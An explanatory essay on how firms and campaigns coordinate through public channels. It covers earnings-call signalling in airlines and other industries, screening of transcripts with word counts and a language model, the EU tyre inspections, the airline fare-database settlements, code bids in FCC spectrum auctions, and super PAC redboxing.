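*Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry* (Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden, 2022) examined whether airlines used earnings calls to coordinate cuts in the number of seats they offered. Azevedo and colleagues, who reused some of the data, report that the three researchers searched 503 earnings-call transcripts from 11 airlines between 2002 and 2016 for phrases about capacity discipline, then read the results. They marked a transcript as collusive only if all three agreed, which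 they did for about a third of the transcripts. When all the legacy carriers (the long-established network airlines) on a route had talked about capacity discipline, the number of seats on that route fell by about 2 percent in the following quarter, which is more than half of the average quarter-to-quarter change.

Comparing routes partly answers the objection that shared conditions explain the cuts. An earnings call covers an airline's whole network, while the mix of airlines differs from route to route. A national recession should reduce seats on a route whether or not every airline on it has been talking about discipline. But airlines plan schedules ahead, so executives may have been describing cuts they had already decided on. In that case, the effect of the talk itself could be smaller than 2 percent.

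The evidence on chicken is weaker. After an industry fair in January 2008, executives of several large US producers said publicly that they would raise prices or cut production, and the chief financial officer of Pilgrim's said the rest of the market would have to take on a fair share. Sheng and Vukina (2024) counted how often chicken companies used words such as "cut", "discipline", "reduction" and "adjustment" on earnings calls. According to Azevedo and colleagues' summary, a 1 percent increase in their frequency was associated with a fall in output of 1 to 1.5 percent, depending on the measure of output.

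Taken literally, the estimate means that one more such word in a call that already had twenty is associated with a fall of 5 to 7.5 percent. A single word probably doesn't cause so large a fall, and a likelier explanation is that companies talk about cutting production when they are about to cut it. US prosecutors have also presented evidence that chicken producers were communicating privately from 2012, so any effect in those years could have come from the private talks.

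Another way to deal with shared conditions is to ask whether a cut in output made sense for a company acting alone. Steel executives told each other at industry meetings from 2005 onwards that they needed to control supply, and several producers then cut output when demand weakened. Falling demand can explain why a company stops making steel it can only sell at a loss, but steel buyers claimed in court that the producers had given up output they could have sold at a profit. The judge found it plausible that none of them would have done this without coordinating. The case ended in settlements worth $193.9 million, so no court decided whether the claim was true.

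### When secret talks become riskier

If firms use public statements to replace secret talks, they should disclose more in public when secret talks become riskier. Leniency programmes raise that risk by offering a member of a cartel (a group of firms that collude) a reduced penalty, or none, for reporting the others. Bourveau, She and Zaldokas (2020) studied what companies disclosed as these programmes spread, in *Corporate Disclosure as a Tacit Coordination Mechanism*. According to Azevedo and colleagues, the study found that firms revealed more proprietary information in their financial disclosures, including earnings calls, even though companies usually try to keep such information from competitors.

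Conversely, Kepler (2021) found in *Private Communication Among Competitors and Public Disclosure* that companies said less in public about their production decisions and expected business conditions after forming strategic alliances. These alliances give competitors a lawful opportunity to talk in private.

Substitution between private and public talk accounts for both findings, though each also has other possible explanations. A government that toughens its cartel law may also be pressing companies to tell investors more, and a company in an alliance may go quiet to protect its partner's secrets, but neither of these explains both findings. Pawliczek and colleagues (2022) provide further evidence. They found that companies disclosed more about their business conditions and strategies on earnings calls as common ownership (the same investors owning shares in competing firms) increased. Such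 investors gain less when one of their companies takes customers from another.

All three studies measured what companies disclosed, and companies can disclose more without prices rising. The studies therefore support the idea that some communication becomes public when private talk gets riskier, but they can't show how much collusion continues. Harrington thinks public statements are less likely than secret meetings to produce successful collusion, and that firms accept this in return for a lower chance of conviction.

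Some firms may use both private and public channels. More than 15 makers of generic drugs have faced claims that they fixed prices in private. In September 2013, the chief executive of one of them, Lannett, said on an earnings call that his company tended to lead on price and hoped competitors would follow. If the claims are true, statements like this may have reassured the other companies that the agreement still held and spared them a risky meeting. Suspicious public statements may therefore help a competition authority find a secret cartel.

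### Searching the record

Public statements leave a record that anyone can search, but it is enormous. Duso and colleagues built a tool to search 366,937 transcripts of earnings calls that nearly 15,000 companies held between 2004 and 2022.

Their tool counts word pairs from two lists. One has 108 pairs about strategy, such as "reduce capacity" and "rational pricing", and the other has 503 pairs about competition, such as "industry should" and "competitor will". More than half of the calls contain no strategy pairs, and more than half contain no competition pairs, but about 20 percent contain both. That is still far too many to read, so the researchers suggest looking for companies that score high quarter after quarter and whose competitors score high at the same time.

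Counting words is a crude method because it gives "we will reduce capacity" and "we will not reduce capacity" the same score, and it counts "price increase" even when the phrase refers to raw materials. The researchers accept that they will miss many cases because an authority with few investigators needs a handful of strong leads and can't chase weak ones.

Azevedo and colleagues instead used a language model to score 498,602 transcripts from 18,694 companies. They used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and newer models might well do better. It scored each transcript from 0 to 100 for signs that the company was trying to coordinate with competitors. Because its scores can vary between attempts, the researchers had it score the suspicious transcripts ten more times and took the average. Harrington then read the excerpts that the model had picked out from the highest-scoring transcripts.

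| Stage | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Whole collection, 2002 to April 2025 | 498,602 |
| Score of at least 75 on the first attempt | 4,360 |
| Average of at least 75 over eleven attempts | 600 |
| Highest scores, which Harrington checked | 301 |
| Collusive content in Harrington's judgement | 109 |

The 600 transcripts are 0.12 percent of the collection. Harrington rejected 192 of the 301 he checked, so 64 percent were false alarms. Collusive statements are so rare that most alarms can be false even if the model rarely misjudges a transcript. The researchers also tested the model on transcripts that people had already rated, mostly from airlines and U-Haul. Only one of the 254 harmless transcripts in that set passed both rounds of scoring, an error rate of about 0.4 percent. At that rate, the whole collection would have produced nearly 2,000 false alarms, more than three times the number of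 transcripts that passed, so the true rate must have been lower.

The model also missed most of the 135 transcripts in the test set that people had rated as collusive. Of these, 42 passed the first round and only 17 passed both. To miss fewer, an investigator would have to read thousands of transcripts instead of hundreds.

Reading 301 sets of excerpts to find 109 is still worthwhile for an authority. The 109 transcripts came from 71 companies, and only 21 of the transcripts belonged to episodes that researchers or courts already knew about. In one of the new ones, from February 2018, the chief executive of Kirby, a tank barge operator, said his company had removed 830,000 barrels of capacity and the industry needed to remove 1.5 to 2 million. He said the market would recover sooner if others did their part.

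Most of the statements concerned supply or capacity. In 40 of the 109 transcripts, a company approved of cuts the industry had already made, and in another 30 it said the industry needed to make cuts or show discipline. Companies said the industry needed higher prices in only 12. Executives may find it easier to explain to investors why a factory should close than why customers should pay more, though the researchers didn't test this.

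Harrington was the only auditor, and he knew the model had given every transcript a high score. He judged whether a statement could help competitors coordinate, but did not check whether competitors cut output or raised prices afterwards. The 109 transcripts are therefore leads, and do not establish how common successful collusion is.

### The tyre investigation

The European Commission, which enforces competition law for the European Union, has acted on such leads. In January 2024 it made surprise inspections at several makers of replacement tyres. The companies included Michelin, Goodyear, Bridgestone and Continental, according to MLex's *Michelin fighting antitrust dawn raids at EU court today* (2025). The Commission suspected that they had coordinated prices, partly through public statements. An early version of the word-pair search by Duso and colleagues helped to draw its attention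 to the industry. They describe it as the first investigation that the Commission has opened solely on the basis of screening public data. (One of them, Geza Sapi, works for the Commission and has been involved in the case.)

The European Commission can act against more kinds of coordination than American authorities can under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers both agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without reaching an agreement. These practices can include some exchanges of information and some advance price announcements.

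Michelin asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision that ordered the inspection. The court ruled on 9 July 2025, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has published a summary of the ruling. Michelin first argued that the decision was too vague because it used expressions such as "and/or", "including" and "at least". The court rejected this argument because the decision identified the suspected conduct as coordinating prices, especially wholesale prices, and exchanging sensitive commercial information, including through public channels. The court also reasoned that the Commission couldn't be expected to describe an infringement exactly before investigating it.

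Michelin also argued that the inspection violated its right to privacy on its own premises, so the court examined the Commission's evidence. Before inspecting a company, the Commission needs sufficiently serious indications of an infringement, but not proof. If the evidence allows several interpretations, the Commission's only has to be plausible, and weak indications can strengthen each other. The court found that the Commission had met this standard for the main period under suspicion. The law firm Ashurst concludes that statements on earnings calls can be serious enough to justify an inspection.

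The Commission's evidence for an earlier period fell short, and the court annulled that part of the decision as arbitrary. The European Rubber Journal's *Michelin wins partial EU court victory in anti-trust case* (2025) reports that the Commission can't use evidence it seized about this period, which ended on 16 January 2019. Michelin said on 17 July that it did not intend to appeal, according to the same journal's *Michelin welcomes EU court ruling in antitrust case* (2025).

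The court decided only whether the Commission could search Michelin's offices, not whether any tyre maker had colluded, and Michelin is still presumed innocent. Duso and colleagues described the investigation as ongoing in October 2025, and Azevedo and colleagues still referred to it as a current case in March 2026.

### What investors would lose

Companies object that investors need to know what they plan to charge and produce, and that executives who fear an investigation may stop saying anything useful. But the EU's General Court has made clear that a statement can break competition law even if it meets a company's other transparency obligations, according to the law firm Noerr in *AI-assisted analysis of companies' public communications triggers EU Commission's antitrust Dawn Raids* (2025).

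Harrington agrees that courts should be careful not to discourage legitimate statements. He wants the Justice Department to publish guidance warning companies about referring to their rivals' future prices or output. His examples include calling for an industry-wide cut in supply and announcing a price rise that will last only if rivals follow.

The false alarms in the transcript search suggest that such guidance would still let executives tell investors a lot. In 163 of the 192 transcripts that Harrington rejected, the company had discussed its own conduct or the state of the market without connecting it to what competitors or the industry should do. Many of these companies told investors that they were cutting supply or raising prices, which Harrington's guidance would have allowed.

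But some information about rivals matters to investors. AirTran would earn income from bag fees only if it introduced one, and that decision depended on Delta. Under guidance like Harrington's, Fornaro could have told the analyst that AirTran had no fee but had the software to start one. He would have had to refuse the follow-up question about Delta, and AirTran's shareholders would have known less about their own company.

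## What happens when regulators limit what the public channel can carry?

Harrington's guidance would leave earnings calls open but restrict what executives may say about rivals during them. American regulators took a similar approach to a shared database of airline fares and to auctions of radio licences. Both channels had to stay open, since travel agents need to know what a flight costs and bidders in an open auction need to know what price to beat. Regulators tried to remove only the details that competitors had been using as messages. Airline fares fell during the government's investigation and rose again after the settlement. In the auctions, signs of coordination seem to have become rarer, though the evidence is weaker.

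### Fares that nobody could buy

In the late 1980s, nearly every US airline sent its fares to the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), which the large airlines owned jointly. ATP sent the latest changes to the airlines and to travel agents' computer booking systems at least once each weekday.

An airline could attach dates to a fare in the database. The first ticket date was the future day when a fare was supposed to go on sale, and the last ticket date was the day when a current fare was supposed to end. The airline could still postpone either date or drop the fare altogether. A footnote code such as "A" or "32" identified the dates, and an airline could put the same code on any group of fares to show they belonged together.

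The government sued eight airlines and ATP in December 1992. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1992) explains how airlines could negotiate with these dates and codes. One airline would file higher fares on a set of routes, with a first ticket date two weeks away. A rival that agreed would file the same fares with the same date, and one that didn't could file different fares or add other routes. If a rival didn't match the increase, the others postponed the date. A Continental employee wrote that the new fares "can be delayed again and again until we have the full cooperation" of the other carriers. When all the important competitors had filed the same increase for the same day, the old fares disappeared and the new ones went on sale. Until then, every airline was still selling at the old fares, so none lost passengers by proposing an increase.

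The airlines could also trade an increase on one route for an increase on another. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994) gives an example from April 1989, when American was offering discount fares on a few flights a day between its hubs in Dallas and Chicago. Demand for Delta's flights on that route was low, so Delta offered the discount on all of them. American matched Delta, but with a last ticket date only a few days away. It also filed the discount again for only two flights, starting at a later date. Then it filed the same low fares between Delta's hubs in Dallas and Atlanta, with the same footnote code and last ticket date as its Chicago fares.

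A Delta pricing employee called American's Atlanta fares an "obvious retaliation". Delta withdrew its discounts and filed new ones for only two flights, and American withdrew the Atlanta fares before their last ticket date. Many travellers then paid up to $138 more for a return ticket between Dallas and Chicago.

The footnote code was useful because a price cut is ambiguous. If American had cut its fares to Atlanta without the code, Delta might have taken this as ordinary competition and cut its own fares further. The shared code connected the two routes, so Delta could work out why American had cut the fare and how to make American stop.

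The government said it had identified more than fifty such agreements. An economist working on the case estimated that one of them cost passengers at least $11 million on 29 of the 400 routes it affected. The Justice Department put the total cost at more than $1 billion between 1988 and 1992, according to MLex's *US DOJ reaches antitrust settlement with United, American, Alaska airlines* (1994). The airlines settled without a trial and admitted nothing, so no court tested these figures.

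Outsiders could see only part of this exchange. Travel agents saw fares for one route at a time, without the footnote codes, while the airlines had software that sorted every change by route, date and code. The department therefore called the exchange "essentially private", even though much of the same data went to the booking systems.

The last ticket dates weren't much use to travellers either, because they were wrong 54 percent of the time on average. A fare could disappear before its date or stay on sale after it.

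### What the settlements removed

United and USAir settled on the day the government sued, and their consent decree became final in November 1993. The other six airlines and ATP accepted nearly identical terms in March 1994. Their decree became final that August and ran for ten years.

The decrees banned first ticket dates outright, so every fare an airline published had to be one that a customer could buy at once. An airline could use a last ticket date only if it advertised the date to the public or was matching another airline's fare. Further bans dealt with likely substitutes:

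- An airline couldn't use two different footnote codes for identical information, or attach a code to an empty footnote. Such a code could only link fares or draw a rival's attention to them.
- It couldn't hide messages in the names of its fares, for instance by including a rival's initials.
- It couldn't file a higher fare while still selling an otherwise identical cheaper one. No sensible customer would buy the higher fare, so only competitors would take any interest in it.
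- ATP couldn't show fare changes to the airlines before it sent them to the booking systems.

The airlines could still publish their current fares, watch their rivals' fares and match them. They could also tell the public that rising costs would push fares up, as long as they gave no dates and no amounts for particular routes. The department thought such general statements were unlikely to help airlines coordinate. The later calls for capacity discipline suggest it may have underestimated these statements, although those calls concerned seats rather than fares and many came after the decree expired.

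The main effect of the decrees was to make proposing a higher fare costly. Suppose an airline sells 1,000 tickets a day on a route at $200 and would like to charge $220. Under the old system, it could file the higher fare to take effect in two weeks and lose nothing if its rivals ignored it. Under the decrees, it has to start charging $220. If its rivals stay at $200 and 400 of its passengers switch, its revenue falls by $68,000 a day, from $200,000 to $132,000.

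But if the rivals follow after one day and the passengers return, the airline earns an extra $20,000 a day from then on and makes up the loss in less than four days. It could reduce the loss further by raising the fare late on a Saturday, when few people are booking, and withdrawing the increase on Monday if nobody has followed. The decrees therefore stopped airlines from negotiating at length without risk of losing money, but an airline could still propose a simple increase by raising its own fare.

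### Fares after the settlement

*Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?* (Miller, 2010) compares parts of the market that the case was likely to affect with parts where it was likely to matter less. Fares fell in response to the investigation but rose after the settlement, while ticket sales in the affected markets declined. Higher demand would normally have increased both fares and ticket sales, so this pattern looks more like a return to weaker competition. Miller concludes that the case had "at best a temporary effect" on collusion.

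The airlines may have competed harder during the investigation because anything they filed could become evidence. After settling, they knew exactly which messages the government objected to. Alternatively, they may have needed time to learn how to coordinate fares without ticket dates. Both explanations fit a fall in fares followed by a rise, so fares alone can't show which is right.

According to the government, one airline used travel dates, which limit when a passenger may fly, as a substitute for the restricted dates. The decrees allowed travel dates because they have ordinary uses, such as selling winter flights to Florida in the summer. The department had warned in 1992 that airlines might use them to coordinate, and that this would break the rules.

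In August 2004 the Department of Justice accused American of doing so. American had published a fare that required passengers to book further in advance than before, but only for travel after a future date. The department's *Justice Department Settles Civil Contempt Claim Against American Airlines Inc* (2004) explains that this date meant little to customers but greatly reduced American's risk of losing them to airlines without the stricter requirement. Airlines could therefore use a travel date much as they had used the old first ticket date.

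American paid $3 million, again without admitting anything. That is much less than the $11 million the government's economist had attributed to one agreement on 29 routes, though the two sums concern different conduct. The department filed its case four days before the ten-year decree was due to expire.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Settlement Agreement and Order* (2004) then barred American for seven years from using travel dates to start or match a fare increase. American also couldn't use them to start or extend a "cross market initiative", meaning a fare cut on a rival's important route in response to what the rival had done elsewhere. The court still had to let American use travel dates for holidays, seasons and new services. A change counted as a fare increase only if American had reason to know that it would lose ticket sales unless other airlines matched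 the change. Enforcing this rule requires judging what American could have expected, which is harder than checking whether a date appears in a database.

The Dutch competition authority tried a narrower restriction. In January 2014 it accepted commitments from KPN, T-Mobile and Vodafone, the mobile phone companies whose public statements it had investigated, not to talk publicly about future prices or other terms before making a final decision. It did not establish that any of them had broken the law. The commitments would rule out a statement like the one KPN made in 2009, if KPN was still waiting to see how T-Mobile would react. But a company that had made up its mind could still announce a price rise in advance, and its rivals could follow. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a decision is final, because a company can change its mind after announcing one.

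### Bids that named a market

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has auctioned radio licences since 1994. Bidders who apply for licences in the same markets may not discuss their strategies with each other, as Bajari and Yeo explain in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (2008). But in the early auctions, the FCC published every bid and the bidder's name after each round, and some bidders used this public channel to communicate despite the ban.

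Many licences were on sale at once, and bidding on all of them stayed open until a round passed without a new bid. In the auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997, the FCC sold three licences (blocks D, E and F) in each of 493 numbered markets. Bidders could enter any whole-dollar amount above a minimum. Bids often ran to hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, so a bidder could place a code bid, one whose last three digits were a market number, at almost no extra cost.

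Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, describe how two companies, USWest and McLeod, competed for the D licence in Rochester, Minnesota (market 378). McLeod also held the high bids on E licences in two Iowa towns, Waterloo ($287,000) and Marshalltown ($56,000). USWest had shown no recent interest in either.

| Round | Rochester (378) | Waterloo | Marshalltown |
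|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | McLeod $795,000 | | |
| 59 | USWest $875,000 | USWest $313,378 | |
| 60 | | McLeod $345,000 | |
| 62 | McLeod $963,000 | | |
| 64 | USWest $1,059,000 | | USWest $62,378 |
| 65 | | | McLeod $69,000 |

In round 59, USWest raised its bid on Rochester and outbid McLeod in Waterloo with a bid ending in 378. McLeod had to offer $58,000 more than before to get Waterloo back. When McLeod bid on Rochester again, USWest used the same tactic in Marshalltown. McLeod then stopped bidding on Rochester, and USWest won it.

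USWest took a risk with these bids, because if McLeod had given up Waterloo, USWest might have had to pay $313,378 for a licence it apparently didn't want. A bidder can lose money by making this kind of threat, which makes it more believable than cheap talk. The digits 378 served the same purpose as American's footnote code, because they showed McLeod which of its actions had provoked the bid.

Everyone else could also read the digits in code bids. When Mercury used them, its rival High Plains asked the FCC to disqualify Mercury. AT&T used one code bid early in the auction and then retaliated without codes. Cramton and Schwartz suggest that a company as large as AT&T had much to lose by attracting the FCC's attention.

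### Retaliation without a code

Two other bidders, NextWave and NorthCoast, were competing for Canton, Ohio. NextWave had held the high bid on Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, for more than a hundred rounds when NorthCoast outbid it there. NextWave paid $256,000 more to take Harrisburg back, and NorthCoast won Canton. NorthCoast's Harrisburg bid did end in 011, but NorthCoast ended many of its bids that way, as a signature. NextWave could tell that the bid was about Canton from its timing and from who had made it.

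To see how common such tactics were, Cramton and Schwartz had a program search all 23,157 bids for ones that looked like punishment. They then examined the results by hand and kept 37 episodes. They counted an episode as successful if the bidder won the licence it wanted within five rounds of retaliating.

Bidders succeeded in 12 of the 23 episodes in which they used market numbers and in 7 of the 14 in which they didn't. The samples are too small for a firm comparison, and the researchers left out some cases without market numbers in which the rival gave way almost immediately. Still, these results don't suggest that bidders needed the code.

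Laboratory auctions support the same conclusion. In experiments published in 2007, the economists Anthony Kwasnica and Katerina Sherstyuk had people bid for several items at once without letting them talk. Bidders who met repeatedly often kept prices low by signalling with their bids, dividing the items or taking turns to win, depending on the setting.

### How much the signals were worth

Only 6 of the 153 bidders in the 1996–97 auction signalled regularly, but they won about 40 percent of the spectrum by population covered. They paid about $2.50 per person covered on the D and E blocks, while the other bidders paid $4.34. On the F block, which the FCC had reserved for smaller companies and where competition was stronger, both groups paid nearly the same, at $1.67 and $1.65.

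The gap on the D and E blocks is partly due to Sprint, which didn't signal and paid $6.16. Without Sprint, the non-signallers' average falls to $3.58, still well above what the signallers paid. After adjusting for Sprint's purchases and for differences between markets, such as population and income, Cramton and Schwartz estimated $3.06 for the signallers and $4.41 for the rest. That doesn't prove that signalling made the licences cheaper, because the bidders who signalled may have been more patient or better at spotting a bargain.

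A direct estimate of the damage is much smaller. The researchers used prices in markets where nobody had signalled to predict what the licences won through successful signalling would otherwise have cost. They estimated that the FCC lost $12.3 million or $17.5 million, depending on the method, which is less than 1 percent of the auction's revenue of more than $2 billion. Some of the punishing bids raised prices, because the bidder being punished had to pay more to keep its licence.

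Cramton and Schwartz warn against concluding that signalling was harmless. Bidders retaliated mainly where a rival was already driving up the price, so the licences they won this way were probably more contested than most. The threat of retaliation may also have kept rivals out of other markets, keeping prices low there without any actual retaliation. The direct estimate doesn't count such markets as affected, and it uses their prices as a baseline to work out what the contested licences should have cost.

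The researchers had advised the Justice Department on these auctions, and they call their evidence of bidders' intentions circumstantial. But the eventual winner of market 378 bid $313,378, and the second bid ending in 378 makes coincidence hard to believe.

### A menu of bids

The FCC first stopped letting bidders type in their own amounts and had them choose from a short on-screen menu. In two of the auctions that Bajari and Yeo studied, the menu offered nine bids for each licence, starting at the minimum acceptable bid and rising in steps of about 10 percent. Because the FCC's system set the amounts, bidders could no longer use the digits to include a market number.

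Bidders could still see who had outbid them, and retaliation continued. In a 2006 auction with such a menu, T-Mobile had held the high bid on Hawaii since round 55. Then a smaller company, Cavalier Wireless, outbid it. In round 117 T-Mobile retook Hawaii and also bid on Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier had held the high bid since round 62. It was T-Mobile's only bid on Columbia in the auction. Cavalier took Columbia back in the next round and never bid on Hawaii again.

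The FCC had considered hiding the bidders' identities in that auction. It decided to publish them if the bidders together were eligible to buy at least three times the spectrum on offer, because it reasoned that strong competition would protect the auction. The ratio was 3.04, so the FCC published the names.

### Hidden names

In its 2008 auction of frequencies around 700 megahertz, the FCC published only the highest bid on each licence after each round and kept the bidders' names secret until the auction ended. A company that was outbid on a licence could no longer tell which rival to punish or which other licences that rival was bidding on.

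Some bidders objected to hiding names. MetroPCS argued that smaller companies needed to see who else was bidding, because interest from established firms reassured their lenders that the licences were worth the money. Cramton, who had helped document the code bids, argued in a letter on AT&T's behalf that anonymity would make the auction less efficient.

Bajari and Yeo compared four large auctions held under different rules. They looked for jump bids, which exceed the minimum by more than 5 percent and can intimidate rivals or signal to them. They also looked for bidders who raised their own winning bids, which is odd for someone who only wants to buy cheaply. For the last two auctions, they also counted retaliatory bids. Their strictest test for retaliation required, among other things, that the bidder had recently lost a licence to the rival and had otherwise shown no interest in the licence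 it bid on to retaliate.

| | 1995–96 | 2000–01 | 2006 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid menu | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Names visible | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jump bids | 4.3% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| Raising one's own bid | 2.04% | 0.23% | 0.08% | 0.77% |
| Episodes of retaliation, strictest test | Not counted | Not counted | 38 | 17 |

Episodes of retaliation fell from 38 in the 2006 auction to 17 in the 2008 auction. Because the 2008 auction had more than twice as many bids, the rate fell even more, from about 2.3 episodes per thousand bids to 0.5. Bidders in 2008 couldn't see whom they were punishing, so it isn't obvious why there were any episodes at all. Some bidders may have guessed, but most of the 17 were probably coincidences that looked like retaliation. If so, some of the 38 in 2006 were coincidences too.

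Their other test checked whether bidders responded to prices as ordinary buyers would. Suppose two licences, A and B, each cost $5 million, and a company bids on A. In the next round A costs $6 million and B costs $8 million, and the company switches to B. A buyer who only wanted the better deal would not switch, because B has become more expensive compared with A. The company may have had another reason to bid on B, such as punishing a rival.

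More formally, let S be the set of licences a company bids on in one round and S′ the set it bids on in another. If it always picks the set that gives it the most value for the price, then

cost of S − cost of S′ at the first round's prices ≤ cost of S − cost of S′ at the second round's prices.

The test can be run without knowing what the licences are worth to the company, because those values cancel out. In the 1995–96 auction, a substantial share of the bidders who changed their sets failed the test in almost every round before the 93rd. In the 2008 auction, all such bidders passed in most rounds after the 33rd. The results of the other two auctions fell in between.

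Bajari and Yeo call their evidence descriptive because a lot besides the rules changed between the auctions. The first was for small companies and had no minimum opening bids, while Verizon and AT&T bought most of the spectrum in 2008. Jump bids also fell partly because the 2008 menu had at most three options for each licence. Companies sometimes fail the price test for innocent reasons, for example because they want neighbouring licences together or run short of money. And wary bidders may have found subtler ways to coordinate that these tests would miss.

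Also, only one of the four auctions had no menu, and only one hid bidders' names. The four didn't include the 1996–97 auction with the code bids, so we can't tell directly from the comparison how the menu affected code bidding. The case for hiding names is based mostly on the comparison between 2006 and 2008, along with the argument that it is hard to retaliate against someone you can't identify.

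The FCC still restricts both private talk and public information. It held its most recent large auction, Auction 113, in June 2026, under procedures it had published the previous December (FCC, 2025). According to the law firm Phillips Lytle (2026), the FCC applied its standard "limited information" and anti-collusion rules. But the format is different. In the version the FCC proposed, bidders indicate in each round how many licences they want at the current prices, and the auction ends when demand no longer exceeds supply for any licence.

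Seventeen companies qualified, and the auction raised $3.5 billion in 22 rounds, according to Telecompaper's *US raises USD 3.5 billion in auction of 5G spectrum*. The FCC said this was more than expected. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about whether the companies coordinated, because revenue depends on how badly they want the spectrum.

### Why the two cases may have come out differently

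Part of the difference may arise because Miller measured fares, while Bajari and Yeo counted types of bid. If Miller had counted first ticket dates, the airline decrees would have looked like a great success, because the airlines had to stop using them. Prices are a poor guide to the success of the auction rules, because the types of licence and the state of the industry changed too much between the two auctions. The average price for the same amount of spectrum per person was nearly eight times as high in 2000–01 as in 2006.

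Even so, there are good reasons to expect hiding bidders' names to work better than banning ticket dates. An airline has to show passengers its name and its fare, so after the decrees its rivals could still see every fare cut and who had made it. They could respond quickly, which makes undercutting less attractive, as in the example of the two firms sharing a profit of 10. The FCC, by contrast, could withhold names during an auction because a bidder can decide what a licence is worth to it without them, even if some bidders would like to know.

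The FCC also built its restriction into the bidding system. Bidders can't submit an amount that isn't on the menu, so nobody has to judge what a bidder meant by an unlisted amount. The airline decrees, by contrast, relied partly on judgements about purpose, such as whether an airline had filed a fare "solely to communicate". To enforce them, the government had to notice a violation and go to court.

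Airlines also have more opportunities to rebuild their understanding. They compete on thousands of routes every day, and a price cut on one can bring a response on another. Federico Ciliberto's *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* found that airlines with more routes in common set more similar prices and changed them less. Miller found that such contact became less important during the airline case and then regained its importance.

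Spectrum bidders also meet in many markets, which is how USWest could punish McLeod in Iowa for bidding in Minnesota. But once an auction ends, nobody can outbid the winner of a licence. The large phone companies do return for later auctions, and the FCC reveals the bidders' names after each one, so a company could still retaliate the next time, although it might have to wait years.

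## How do candidates and super PACs coordinate through public websites?

The FCC could hide bidders' names because companies can bid without knowing them. Candidates, however, remain free to publish their plans and arguments because voters need to hear from them. Many candidates for the US Congress also use their websites to tell super PACs which advertisements they want. Campaign staff call this redboxing, after the red border that often surrounds the instructions.

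### Why the law needs a test for coordination

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed limits on gifts to candidates but struck down most limits on campaign spending. As Bailey explains in *Redboxing, Reverse Redboxing, and Buckley*, the Court thought a donor expresses support for a candidate equally well by giving $1 or $1 million. A limit on gifts therefore restricts little speech, unlike a limit on spending.

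The Court also thought that independent spending carried less risk of corruption, because the spender and the candidate haven't arranged to exchange the spending for a favour. This reasoning holds only if the spending really is independent, so federal law treats spending as a contribution if the spender acts in cooperation, consultation or concert with a candidate, or at the candidate's "request or suggestion".

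This line began to matter much more in 2010, when court decisions cleared the way for super PACs. Sharma, in *Voters Need to Know*, counts 83 registered that year and more than 2,000 by the end of the 2018 elections. Their spending grew from about $62 million in the 2010 elections to more than $2 billion in those of 2020. Most of the money comes from very few people. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The Illusion of Independence*, the top 100 individual donors supplied between 66 and 77 percent of it in every election cycle. (The Campaign Legal Center lobbies and sues for stricter campaign finance rules.)

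A super PAC that has to guess what a candidate wants may pick the wrong theme or advertise in the wrong city. But the legal scholars Michael Gilbert and Brian Barnes, whose argument Sharma describes, point out that a rich donor can make up for bad guesses by spending more. If guessing makes an advertisement 20 percent less useful, $1.25 million of advertising based on guesses helps the candidate as much as $1 million of advertising that follows the candidate's wishes. Gilbert and Barnes therefore doubt that rules against coordination do much to prevent corruption. When a candidate posts those wishes publicly in a redbox, the donor doesn't have to spend the extra $250,000.

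### How the red box got its meaning

Sharma interviewed a consultant and a lawyer who had worked with the parties while the practice was developing. Soon after the 2010 decisions, party staff advised candidates to post their best attacks on their opponents online, hoping that super PACs would pick them up. This led to little spending because super PACs couldn't tell which messages were for them and which were for voters. After the election, people from the campaigns, the parties and the super PACs met to compare notes and settled on a red box to mark messages meant for super PACs.

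These people could agree on their code face to face, unlike rivals who have never spoken privately. Many also moved between campaigns, party committees and super PACs, taking the code with them. The rules on coordination mostly cover particular advertisements, so they did little to stop staff from discussing, between elections, how to mark a web page. When super PACs later complained that checking dozens of websites every day took too long, campaigns began putting dates on their redboxes and the parties collected them on central sites.

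Redboxes also developed standard wording, and "Voters need to know" became a common opening. If a redbox says voters need to "see" something, the campaign probably wants television advertisements. "Read" means direct mail, and "see on the go" likely means digital advertising. In 2020 the Democrats' House campaign committee posted that men in one California district, especially Democrats, independents under 50 and Latinos, needed to read and see on the go that the Republican candidate was breaking his promise to be a moderate. Many redboxes also link to documents that back up the claims, which protects the super PAC and the television stations if the opponent sues. Some offer B-roll, spare video footage that a super PAC can cut into its own advertisement.

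A candidate can post more detailed instructions than any executive gives competitors on an earnings call because he and an allied super PAC want nearly the same thing, while competing firms do not. The super PAC has little reason to doubt him when he names the message that would help him most, and he doesn't need to threaten to punish it for ignoring him. The super PAC doesn't need to reply and can just run the advertisement. The main drawback for the candidate is that his opponent can also read the page and prepare for the attack.

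### A redbox and the three-part test

On 11 October 2018, Senator Jon Tester's campaign changed 56 words on its website. Tester, a Democrat, was running for re-election in Montana against Matt Rosendale. The new text, behind a red box, claimed Rosendale was no friend of veterans and listed four of his votes in the state legislature. It linked to seven pages of news clippings and voting records.

Five days later, two outside groups, VoteVets and Majority Forward, bought $850,000 of airtime. In their advertisement, a Vietnam veteran looked into the camera and criticized Rosendale for each of the four votes.

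The Federal Election Commission (FEC) uses a three-part test to decide whether an advertisement like this was coordinated. All three parts must be met.

**Payment.** Someone other than the candidate or party must have paid for at least part of the advertisement. VoteVets and Majority Forward paid for this one.

To meet the content requirement, an advertisement must be a public communication of a kind the rules cover, such as one that promotes a federal candidate's election or defeat shortly before the vote. This one attacked Rosendale three weeks before election day.

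**Conduct.** The candidate and the spender must have dealt with each other in one of six ways, four of which could matter here.

One of these standards covers republication, in which a group reuses a campaign's material, such as by putting a candidate's online video on television. The veterans' advertisement borrowed its argument from Tester's website but doesn't seem to have reused any of his footage, so this standard probably doesn't apply.

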